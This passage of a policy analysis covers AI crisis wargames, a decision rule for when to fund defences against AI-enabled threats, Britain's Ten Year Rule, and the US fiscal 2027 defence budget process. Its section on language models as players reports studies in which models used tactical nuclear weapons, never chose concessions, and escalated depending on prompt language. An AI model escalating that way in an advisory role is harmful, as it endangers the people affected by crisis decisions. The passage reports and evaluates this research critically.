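Even if a need comes up in all four sessions, the result is statistically compatible with the need arising in only about 40% of such groups. If it came up in ten sessions out of ten, that minimum would rise to about 69%. Both figures assume that the groups are a random sample, but RAND chose people with an interest in AI or national security, some of them recommended by its own AI policy experts. At most 50 people played Robot Insurgency, and 33 of them were analysts from RAND or other organisations rather than current or former officials. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

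The designers' choices also shape what players ask for. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity, so naturally every group wanted better ways to find it. Their exercise did show how much knowing the attacker's identity changed the response. A study of another set of cyber crisis games, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), offers some support for this. Players in those games responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action".

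Running the same scenario with different people helps separate the effects of the scenario from the habits of one group. Changing the scenario shows whether a need arises only in one scenario. By this standard, the need for independent experts on AI is the best supported, because it came up in exercises about a cyberattack, a race for AGI and a crime wave, and among officials from four countries. But RAND helped design all these exercises, and participants who work on AI policy may have wanted such experts before taking part.

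Running more sessions does not make the stakes real. Nobody dies or loses an election because of a bad decision in a game, and players who know the game will end in two hours may take risks they would avoid in office. They may also cooperate more readily than real departments would, because they have no budgets to protect.

### Language models as players

Senior officials have little time for exercises, but a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of Congress play the United States against an AI agent playing China. CSIS's paper, *Red Kraken*, is named after the agent. The agent's developers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and won a target by having three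 more tokens there than its opponent. The limit forced the lawmakers to make the choices that RAND's players could avoid.

The lawmakers spread out their defences. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and later attacked logistics software that the lawmakers had left exposed. But concentrating tokens is an advantage under the rules. If both sides had 20 tokens and the defender put two on each target, an attacker could win four targets by putting five on each. CSIS concluded that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, and urged Congress to fund such games and work with think tanks such as CSIS. The game exposed gaps in the lawmakers' defences, but one session is not enough to show that Chinese commanders would attack the same targets.

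In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear superpowers in a simulated crisis. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

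The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

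GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, including one who was supposed to be unpredictable, so a model that behaved erratically in that role may only have been following instructions.

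Comparisons with people suggest that models are poor substitutes for human players. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. The models also justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, unlike the ruthless leaders in Payne's games. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, but the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds, a serious weakness if an exercise is meant to show how a general and a treasury secretary would disagree.

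A model can also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. CSIS's account of the Red Kraken game, which Benjamin Jensen co-wrote, does not mention this problem.

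Small changes to a model's instructions can affect its decisions more than the crisis itself does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a game that it was already certain to win. The model launched a nuclear attack in 40% of runs with English instructions and in none with Japanese ones. When Touchent added an order to write out all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93%. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, cut a small model's average escalation score by 57% with a short instruction to think about de-escalation. They take this as evidence that users can control the problem. It also means whoever writes the instructions can largely determine how warlike the simulated leader is. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two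 AI-led nuclear states and say they do not know where the escalation comes from.

Models therefore cannot replace officials in an exercise meant to show what those officials would decide or what they would lack. Experiments like Payne's are more useful for governments that plan to use AI advisers in a crisis, provided the experiments test the exact model and instructions the advisers would use. A ministry could also use models to prepare a game for people, by having the models play a new scenario several hundred times to find faulty rules and undefended targets. It could then use its two hours with senior officials to learn why they choose one response over another.

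## Deciding when to spend: lead time and the cost of delay

Crisis exercises give officials a list of things they would have wanted beforehand. Few governments can afford to buy all of them at once, so officials have to decide which projects must start now and which can wait. To decide, they need to estimate how long each project will take, how likely the threat is to arrive by each date, how much harm a year without protection would do, and how much the government would save by waiting.

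### The decision rule

Let L be the lead time and F(t) the probability that the threat will have arrived within t years. A government that starts its project s years from now will finish it in s + L years. If the threat arrives sooner, the country is exposed until the project is finished.

At each moment t before completion, the chance that the country is already exposed is F(t). Adding up these chances over the whole period gives the expected exposure in years:

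expected exposure = ∫ F(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = s + L

A short delay adds time only at the end of this period, when the probability is F(s + L). If each exposed year costs D, delay therefore adds expected loss at a yearly rate of

D × F(s + L)

The government should start a project now if the expected loss from delay is greater than the savings from waiting, and wait if it is smaller. That loss depends on how likely the threat is when the project would be finished, so officials should not reject a four-year project because the threat is unlikely this year.

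The figures in this example are invented. The planner who gave equal weight to an early and a late forecasting team sees a 5% chance that, within one year, a rival will have AI that can break into well-defended networks, and a 30% chance within four years. We assume that the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, that each exposed year costs $20 billion, and that postponing the project by a year saves $2 billion.

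If the project takes four years, postponing it adds a fifth year of exposure. The probability during that year is at least 30%, so waiting costs at least $6 billion to save $2 billion, and the government should start now. If the project takes one year, postponing it adds a second year of exposure. The probability rises from 5% to about 13% during that year and averages 9.2%, so waiting costs about $1.8 billion to save the same $2 billion. Waiting is better in this case, but only by about $0.2 billion.

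The rule also gives the best completion date. If the savings build up evenly over the year, delay is no longer worthwhile once the probability reaches $2 billion ÷ $20 billion, or 10%. On the straight line, the probability reaches 10% after 1.6 years. A one-year project should therefore start in about seven months, while a four-year project should have started more than two years ago.

A decision to wait also needs a review date. Suppose the government postpones the one-year project and the threat does not arrive in the meantime. The planner should lower the forecast slightly, but the government should then start the project, because a second postponement would still cost about $2.6 billion by leaving the country exposed in a more dangerous year.

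Lead time has to include the wait for legislators to approve the money, which can add a year or more. Cryptographers use a related test, Mosca's inequality, which also includes how long stolen messages would stay sensitive.

### How fragile the answer is

The table shows the cost of postponing each project by a year when one assumption changes. Waiting still saves $2 billion.

| Assumption | One-year project | Four-year project |
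|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.8 billion: wait | At least $6 billion: start |
| An exposed year costs $5 billion | $0.5 billion: wait | At least $1.5 billion: unclear |
| An exposed year costs $10 billion | $0.9 billion: wait | At least $3 billion: start |
| An exposed year costs $40 billion | $3.7 billion: start | At least $12 billion: start |
| The late team is right | $0.3 billion: wait | At least $2 billion: start, narrowly |
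| The early team is right | $3.3 billion: start | At least $10 billion: start |

For the one-year project, the decision reverses if an exposed year costs $22 billion instead of $20 billion, or if the planner's weight on the early team rises from 50% to 56%. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely. The assumption that the probability rises in a straight line from 5% to 30% is also a guess. If the whole rise came just after the first year, waiting would cost $6 billion, and if it came at the end of the fourth year, waiting would cost $1 billion.

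The decision to start the four-year project is much less sensitive because it depends only on the probability after year four. The government should start if an exposed year costs more than about $6.7 billion. Officials who cannot agree on the loss may still agree that it is higher than that.

D should include only the losses that the project would prevent. If better network security stopped 60% of the damage, D would fall from $20 billion to $12 billion, and delaying the four-year project would cost at least $3.6 billion. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds, finds that extra spending is worthless where existing defences already deter the attack, and that faster repair can be worth buying even if attackers get in just as often. In the rule's terms, faster repair lowers the cost of each exposed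 year, and a government can often speed up repair sooner than it can rebuild a network.

The rule also assumes that losses continue for as long as the country is exposed. But a spy may need to steal a submarine design only once, and later protection cannot undo the theft. For a single loss like this, waiting a year costs the value of the secret times the chance that the threat arrives during the extra year. With a $20 billion secret and the same straight line, that is about $1.7 billion for any lead time from one to three years, so a long lead time no longer makes delay more expensive. AI models fit the original rule better because developers keep making new ones, and each year of exposure puts another generation at risk.

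### What waiting is worth

The $2 billion saving could come from several sources. If the project costs $10 billion, postponing it for a year might save $0.4 billion in interest and $0.6 billion because equipment gets cheaper. If there is also a 10% chance that the year's evidence will show that the design is useless, waiting avoids another $1 billion of expected waste.

Economists study this last kind of saving as *real options*. A company that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $1,100 − $800 = $300. Waiting a year and building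 only if the price rises is worth $386, because the owner avoids a 50% risk of paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

The $86 difference is the value of being able to wait. It exists only because the owner cannot get the $800 back and can still invest next year. If the factory cost less than $642, the owner should build at once, because a year's lost revenue would outweigh the risk of a fall in price. Waiting can be worth much more than in this example. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

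A hardened data centre is at least as hard to resell as a widget factory, so the argument applies to governments too. But Pindyck assumes that the factory takes no time to build. If it takes years, a company that waits for good news before starting will miss the first years of high prices. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment when the delay between paying and producing is short, but that moderate uncertainty encourages it when the delay is long enough. A defence ministry that waits is in a similar position, because an enemy can attack before its defences are ready.

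Gathering more information is also worthwhile only if it could change the decision. In the example, a planner with a four-year project should start now regardless of which forecasting team is right, so spending a year finding out would gain nothing. Whether to start the one-year project now does depend on which team is right, so it could be worth waiting for better tests or intelligence on the rival.

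People who disagree about waiting for evidence often assume different lead times. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because countermeasures take time to develop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm could be severe, but puts off work on some other risks. It predicts that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, which would leave time to respond once a danger becomes foreseeable. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base the timing of security measures on demonstrated capabilities.

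Waiting for a closed model to demonstrate an attack before funding a defense works if the defense is a software update or a change in who may enter a building. It fails if the defense takes longer to put in place than the warning period. AISI estimates that downloadable models are less than half a year behind the best closed ones, so a ministry that waits would have only months to prepare before anyone could download a model capable of the same attack. It would have less time if a foreign intelligence service stole the closed model first.

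### Paying in stages

Governments can pay for a project's long-lead items first, such as a building, a power connection or special hardware, and decide on the rest later. The US Navy does something similar when it pays for a submarine's reactor parts years before most of the boat.

Suppose the four-year project costs $10 billion, including $1 billion in the first year for the design, site and power connection. If the savings from waiting are proportional to the money not yet committed, spending that $1 billion now gives up only $0.2 billion of the $2 billion saved by waiting. The government can then still finish in year four and avoid at least $6 billion in expected losses, or at least $2 billion even if the late team is right. If new evidence shows that the project is pointless, the government can stop after a year and lose at most $1 billion.

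Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, analyse projects of this kind, in which the owner pays in steps, cannot build faster than a certain rate and earns nothing until the project is complete. They warn that the usual valuation methods are inadequate for such projects because those methods treat the spending schedule as fixed, although the owner can change it as information arrives.

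Starting a project can also produce information that waiting cannot. In a paper on nuclear power plants, Pindyck separates uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which depend on outside events, from uncertainty about how much work the job will take, which builders resolve only by doing it. Nobody yet knows how much it would cost to protect a large AI data centre to SL5, a level meant to withstand the most capable states. A government would learn much more about this by building a small SL5 data centre than by reading forecasts for several more years.

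Staging fails if the first payment doesn't cover the slowest item. A government that spends a year on design before applying for a grid connection may wait four more years for it. The parts that officials have to order first can also be the ones with the least certain specifications. If nobody knows how thick the shielding must be, ordering the walls early saves time but increases the risk that they will be unsuitable.

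Officials may also find it hard to stop a project once contractors have hired people and legislators have announced the jobs. They can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what evidence would release the next payment and what would end the project. Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, and point out that AI passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. A funding review on a fixed date is more modest, but it requires someone to make a decision.

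### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. This was meant to help the chancellor of the exchequer cut spending enough to balance the budget, according to *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (Peden, 2009). In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, persuaded the cabinet to let the assumption renew itself each day until ministers cancelled it. They did so in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai.

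The Ten Year Rule in effect set F(t) at zero for the next ten years, which implied that delaying a project did no harm as long as it would finish within that time. The 1919 version still gave planners a deadline, since a naval base that took seven years to build would have had to be started by 1922 to be ready in 1929. Under the 1928 version, the ten years restarted every day, so the latest safe starting date for the base was always three years away. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could say on any given day that war was impossible for the next ten years.

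The original assumption was correct as a forecast, since Britain fought no great war between 1919 and 1929. The assumption of ten years without a great war became false in September 1929, ten years before Britain declared war on Germany, but no visible event on that date could have alerted ministers. By 1931 Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wanted to drop the rule, but Foreign Secretary Arthur Henderson successfully defended it.

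Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. The traditional view is that it caused a decade of neglect. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* describes major deficiencies and gaps in capacity that developed while the rule was in force. The head of the navy warned in 1931 that his fleet could not protect Britain's trade in a war. Annual defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but it had already dropped to £189 million by 1921–22 as Britain demobilised after the First World War.

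Revisionists think the rule had much less effect. It hardly influenced the armed forces' plans before 1924. *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* (Ferris 1989) found that Churchill reduced the forces' budgets far less than the chancellors before and after him, and cut proposed programmes rather than existing forces. Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* (2006) argues that Britain never disarmed. Adjusted for the rising value of the pound, military spending stayed about the same from 1924 to 1934. In 1935 the British navy was roughly equal to America's, and in 1940 Britain built about 50% more aircraft than Germany.

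These findings are strong evidence that the rule did not leave Britain defenceless, but weaker evidence that it caused no delay, because a delay would first appear in proposed programmes. A navy can look strong for years after a government stops planning replacement ships. The deciding question is whether the rule also slowed later rearmament by letting factories close and skilled workers leave, which would have lengthened the lead time of everything else. Prospect argues that the arms industry stayed powerful, with some 80,000 workers before rearmament began.

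The dates also limit how far the rule can be blamed. Ministers cancelled it seven and a half years before the war, which left enough time to produce most ships and aircraft. But the cabinet added that the cancellation did not justify higher spending during the Depression. According to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official history, a committee reported on the forces' worst deficiencies only in February 1934, and ministers discussed its report until July. The Political Quarterly also separates the decision to drop the rule from the delay in paying for rearmament. Spending on the armed forces then rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas. By the late 1930s, rearmament was limited by factories and labour as well as money.

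Waiting had some benefits. A large air force bought in 1928 would have consisted mainly of biplanes, and by 1939 Britain needed the Hurricane and the Spitfire, which entered service in 1937 and 1938. Battleships aged more slowly and took longer to build. *King George V* was begun in January 1937 and finished in late 1940, more than a year into the war, though naval treaties had banned new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain could have put off buying most of its aircraft and still paid earlier for designers, dockyards and machine tools, which would have been useful whichever designs it later chose. Peden cautions against judging the 1920s by what happened later, and ministers then had good reasons to expect peace, but no good reason to make that assumption renew itself.

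### Would early spending provoke rivals?

A government that arms early may frighten a rival into doing the same, leaving both poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models how this dilemma can destroy the value of waiting in a race to AGI. Each side fears being second, so it gives too little weight to holding back. If a disaster is equally likely whichever side reaches AGI first, a side that holds back alone gains no protection.

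This is a serious objection to spending that helps a country attack, such as spending on cyber weapons or sensors that could find an enemy's missile submarines. It is a much weaker objection to replacing old encryption, backing up power networks or watching for new diseases, because a rival with no plans to attack loses little from these measures.

Some projects are harder to classify. A hardened data centre protects models from theft, but it could also hide the development of a weapon. Better encryption makes a country safer, but it leaves a rival's intelligence service with less evidence that no attack is coming. A defence good enough to stop retaliation could make it safer to strike first. Officials can ease these fears by publishing a facility's purpose and security standard, or by letting foreign inspectors check limited facts about it. Protection against theft can also slow a race,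 since a country whose models are hard to steal has less reason to rush out the next one.

Provoking a rival matters more to whether a government should build than to when it should start. Suppose announcing the four-year project leads a rival to hurry, which adds five percentage points to F in each year of construction. The expected loss rises by 4 × 5% × $20 billion, or $4 billion, whether the government starts now or next year. The government might avoid some of this increase by choosing a less threatening design.

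### Would it rest on inflated threats?

Agencies and contractors benefit when a threat looks large, and a build-up can continue after the mistake behind it is discovered, as happened with the missile gap. Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development. They compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation that chips improve at a steady pace and became a target for the whole chip industry.

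The decision rule doesn't protect against a bad estimate of D. If officials estimate a large enough loss, delay is unacceptable even when the threat is very unlikely. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, come close to this by arguing that, if transformative AI may arrive soon, virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly will justify its cost. That could be true of each measure on its own, but it doesn't help a government with a limited budget decide what to buy first. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, expect some steps that look unnecessary today to seem obvious in hindsight. Others will turn out to have been unnecessary, and officials can't yet tell which are which.

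A budget office can rank projects by the expected loss each avoids per dollar. A $200 million programme to hire AI testers that avoids $1 billion in losses would then rank above a $10 billion building that avoids $6 billion. Officials should use the same value of D for every project aimed at the same threat, and get at least one estimate from someone who would not receive the money. They can also ask sceptics whether the threat is more than 10% likely to have arrived by the time the four-year project is finished, which is easier to debate than a date for AGI.

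Winter and Bullock's proposals are mostly cheap. They want governments to gather information, protect whistleblowers and learn to test models now, and leave heavier regulation until it is clearly needed. Bullock (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, so at least one government has been able to fund such capacity early. Bullock also admits that officials with new powers may look for excuses to use them. Cheap preparation passes the decision rule at much lower probabilities than a $10 billion building does, so an inflated forecast weakens the case for it less.

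### Would it lock in the wrong technology?

Early buyers risk paying for equipment that becomes obsolete before the threat arrives. If the $10 billion project lasted only five years, every year it stood finished but unneeded would waste about $2 billion. Waiting a year would then save $4 billion instead of $2 billion. The four-year project would still be worth starting, since delaying it costs at least $6 billion, but under the late team's forecast it would probably be better to wait.

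A race can make lock-in more likely by encouraging governments to treat AI as a single project with a finish line. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project for this reason and argues for sustained investment. Applied to protection, this means budgeting for replacements from the start, because a government that spends everything on one secure building will have nothing left when attackers find a way around it.

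Officials can also sort the parts of a project by how fast they age. Land, power connections and trained staff stay useful through several generations of AI, so a government loses little by getting them early. Chips and security software may be out of date within a few years, but a ministry can usually buy them near the end. If the durable parts are also the slow ones, starting them early avoids most of the harm from delay, and the government can choose its chips later. Shielding or cooling built for one type of computer is both slow to build and quick to age. For these parts, a government may have to either build for today's computers and pay again later, or pay more at the start for a design that leaves room for changes.

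## Turning an assessment into a budget

A US agency usually waits about two years to get money for a new defence project. Officials must first win the project a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan and then in the president's budget request. Congress must then pass two kinds of law: an *authorization*, which permits the programme and sets conditions on it, and an *appropriation*, which funds it. Different committees write the two laws and often disagree.

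### From finding to first contract

Suppose the Pentagon's AI steering committee reports on January 31, 2027, its legal deadline, that a group of military networks needs new protection. The president's budget request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, is due the next day. Officials will have settled nearly all of it by then, so funding for that protection would normally have to wait for the fiscal 2029 request.

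| Step | What happens | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pentagon leaders decide which problems the forces must prepare for | Early 2027 |
| Programming | The services and agencies fit projects into a five-year plan | Spring and summer 2027 |
| Budget review | The comptroller and the White House budget office check the costs and make cuts | Autumn 2027 |
| President's request | The White House sends the budget to Congress | February 2028 |
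| Authorization | Congress permits the project | By December 2028 |
| Appropriation | Congress provides the money | October 2028 at the earliest |
| Award | The Pentagon signs a contract | 45 days to more than a year later |

Projects with distant benefits tend to lose out during programming. At a May 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Senator Joni Ernst asked why the Pentagon kept neglecting its laboratories. Janet Wolfson of the Air Force replied that much of this infrastructure is "not for this fight but for the next fight". Army and Navy officials added that barracks, family housing and child care come first. A hardened data centre would have to compete with the same needs for funding.

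The 45 days in the last row come from *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), in which the Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee that the AI office had cut the time for awarding some contracts "from years to as little as 45 days". These contracts were "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules. A large competition under the normal rules can take more than a year.

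At best, the first contract would come in November 2028, about 21 months after the finding. If Congress approved the money in mid-March 2029 instead of October 2028, the contract would come in May 2029, after 27 months. Congress could also add the project to the fiscal 2028 bills and make money available as early as October 2027. A member would have to champion the project, and the committees would have to trust a cost estimate that hadn't gone through most of the Pentagon's own review.

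A wait of 24 months is long compared with the pace of AI. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double about 6.7 times while the project waits:

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

The tasks the best models can do would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours, which is more than a working year. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow about elevenfold, to roughly 290 hours. A model that can do tasks a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as dangerous, but officials who specify protection against the attacks of early 2027 will probably get something outdated. They would do better to specify a result, such as passing an intrusion test that uses the best models available that day.

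The wait also changes which projects are urgent. In the earlier invented example, a government could safely postpone a project that took one year to build. If it must first wait two years for the money, the lead time is three years. Postponing the request by a year would then cost about $5.2 billion in expected losses to save $2 billion, so officials should ask for the money now.

### What a stopgap holds up

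When a fiscal year begins without a new appropriation, Congress usually passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at roughly last year's rate. Under such a law, the Pentagon generally may not start new programmes, speed up production or sign new multiyear purchases. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces operated under one for the entire year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

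Fiscal 2027 also began with a stopgap, which ran until December 11 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). On December 9 the House voted 344–74 to extend it to March 19 (Freking, *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*, 2026). Senate leaders wanted a larger package with a farm bill, a surveillance programme and extra money for munitions. The day before the vote, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had released a similar stopgap, with full-year money only for military construction, veterans and Congress. Under either version, the Pentagon's main accounts would not get full-year funding until at least March.

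By March 19 the wait would have lasted five and a half months, long enough for time horizons to roughly triple at the current rate.

Congress can write in exceptions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) lists $8.1 billion for Columbia-class submarines, $13.2 billion for the Virginia class and $700 million for aircraft carriers. Shipyards, suppliers and members of Congress support these programmes. A new AI project has few such supporters, and its officials may not know by September that they need an exception.

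The authorization act is further along. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 16, the House passed its own on July 22, and negotiators released the agreed text on December 8. Congress has passed this act every year since 1961, but the two chambers again had different plans for passing it. The House was treating it as a separate bill, while the Senate wanted to combine it with the stopgap and other legislation. Any bill that Congress does not finish before the new Congress begins on January 3 will lapse, and Republicans will lose their majority that day.

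### Faster routes

The Pentagon has ways to avoid the two-year wait, but most of them give Congress less time or information to judge the spending.

| Route | Speed | Cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming, which moves money from one purpose to another | Weeks to months | A few committees decide without a vote of Congress, and another programme loses the money |
| A supplemental, which is an extra appropriation outside the yearly cycle | Days to many months | Lawmakers have little time to check a request that officials call an emergency |
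| A flexible fund for a broad purpose | Weeks, once the fund exists | Congress may learn what the money bought only afterwards |
| An "other transaction" | As little as 45 days | Fewer rules on competition and on the cost data companies must supply |

The Army used reprogramming after reviewing its science programme in 2025. Chris Manning, an Army research official, told the May hearing that the Army began moving money at once. It then made the full change in its fiscal 2027 request. Reprogramming works well for adjusting a portfolio, but less well for a $10 billion project, because officials have to take the $10 billion from something else Congress funded.

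How quickly Congress passes a supplemental depends on politics. In 2020 it passed its first pandemic package within two weeks of the White House's request, but the package for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific that President Biden requested in October 2023 took six months. A government that relies on a supplemental to fund protection against AI therefore risks delay if lawmakers disagree about what the emergency is.

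Flexible funds are best for small jobs that nobody can plan two years ahead. Wolfson said that laboratories could use one flexible funding authority for buildings costing up to $15 million, and that the Air Force's laboratory had set aside $136 million under it for the following year. The authority could pay for a secure test room, but not a large data centre.

More flexibility doesn't help if officials don't use it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) found that lawmakers in both chambers worried that the Pentagon wasn't using the flexible powers it already had. The Senate's version of the act added reporting requirements and restricted officials' travel until they met certain objectives. Both measures could push officials to act, but the reports also take up staff time.

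### The fiscal 2027 request

The Department of War (2026) asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. Of this, $1.1 trillion was *discretionary* money, which Congress votes on every year. The other $350 billion was *mandatory* money that Congress would provide once through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Defence spending outside the Pentagon, such as the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work, brings the total to $1.5 trillion. The U.S. government puts the increase over the previous year at 44%. FedFM's *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, an unofficial dashboard, puts the increase in discretionary money alone at 28%.

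FedFM also counts $58.5 billion for AI, including $46 billion for computing infrastructure. These figures are less certain than the Pentagon's totals, because an analyst has to decide which budget lines count as AI. They still suggest that most of the AI money would go to buildings, chips and power, which have longer lead times than software.

The largest increase was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon created in 2025 to work on drones and other autonomous systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon wanted up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Officials had revealed little about the group's functions or progress. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the request depended mainly on reconciliation. FedFM reports $53.6 billion, which is probably the one-time part of the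 request.

Congress has so far offered the group a small fraction of that. House appropriators gave it $1 billion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*) and gave another $1.4 billion to a task force that defends against drones. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, lists $3 billion in additional annual money for the group and $2 billion more for the task force, spread across the military services. The services' usual budget reviews should make this money easier to follow than a single fund of $54.6 billion.

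Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the group received the year before. Under the ordinary stopgap rule, though, it could spend only about $105 million between October 1 and March 19. If the group hired people and planned factories expecting $54.6 billion, it would have to revise its plans several times in one year.

According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026), the final authorization text matches the request for $1.15 trillion in annual national defence funding but leaves out the $350 billion. Republicans will need Democratic votes for the $350 billion unless they pass a reconciliation bill before January 3. Representative Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defence spending panel, had already objected that the trillion-dollar bill came at the expense of education and diplomacy.

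### Annual or one-time money

The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into its annual bill. It argued in its explanatory statement that companies invest in factories and research only if they expect orders to continue. The Pentagon had asked for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear munitions contracts, an approach the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". The committee also pointed out that continuing resolutions do not extend one-time programmes.

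The committee also cited the one-time money that Congress approved in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations. This does not prove that the money was badly managed, because weapons programmes normally have several years to commit their funds. A fair comparison would use annual funds of the same age and purpose.

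Appropriators also have an interest in this argument, because one-time money largely bypasses their committees. A serious weakness of annual money is that a stopgap funding bill can block new AI projects. For a secure building, it might be best to use one-time money for construction and annual money for guards, testing and replacement chips. If the whole project depends on one-time money, the government may have a finished building and no budget to run it.

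The committee is also wary of long commitments, because multiyear contracts tie up a growing share of the budget and leave less for unforeseen needs. The committee kept its total within about $25 million of the president's request while adding money for munitions, partly by paying for ships in instalments. Future Congresses will have to pay the remaining instalments, which will compete for money with whatever AI requires by then.

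### The evidence officials gave

The officials who publicly defended the computing and autonomy requests did not base the sums on a forecast of AI's future capabilities. Stanley told the House subcommittee that the Pentagon's AI and data systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users. These figures show heavy demand for existing tools, but not how many data centres the Pentagon will need in 2030.

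Stanley also compared $150–300 billion of Chinese state investment in energy and computing with "tens of billions" from the US government. The comparison leaves out most American spending. By Stanley's own figures, private companies in the United States spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

The Pentagon's plan has three tiers of computing. The largest centres would use at least 100 megawatts each and train very large models on classified data. The next tier would serve regional commands, and the smallest would fit on trucks or ships. Stanley said the Pentagon would no longer wait three to five years for new infrastructure, because it would use commercial computing power while building its own. That is a reasonable way to handle a long lead time. But Stanley argued that the Pentagon should use commercial innovation instead of competing with it, and did not explain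 why the Pentagon needs to train the largest models itself.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators there were "two big requests", for computing power and for the autonomous warfare group. He justified them by citing the race with China, which he and Senator Elissa Slotkin estimated was 6 to 12 months behind. A lead of that size could as easily justify less spending as more. To set a budget based on the lead, officials would have to estimate how much a given investment would lengthen it and what the extra months would be worth.

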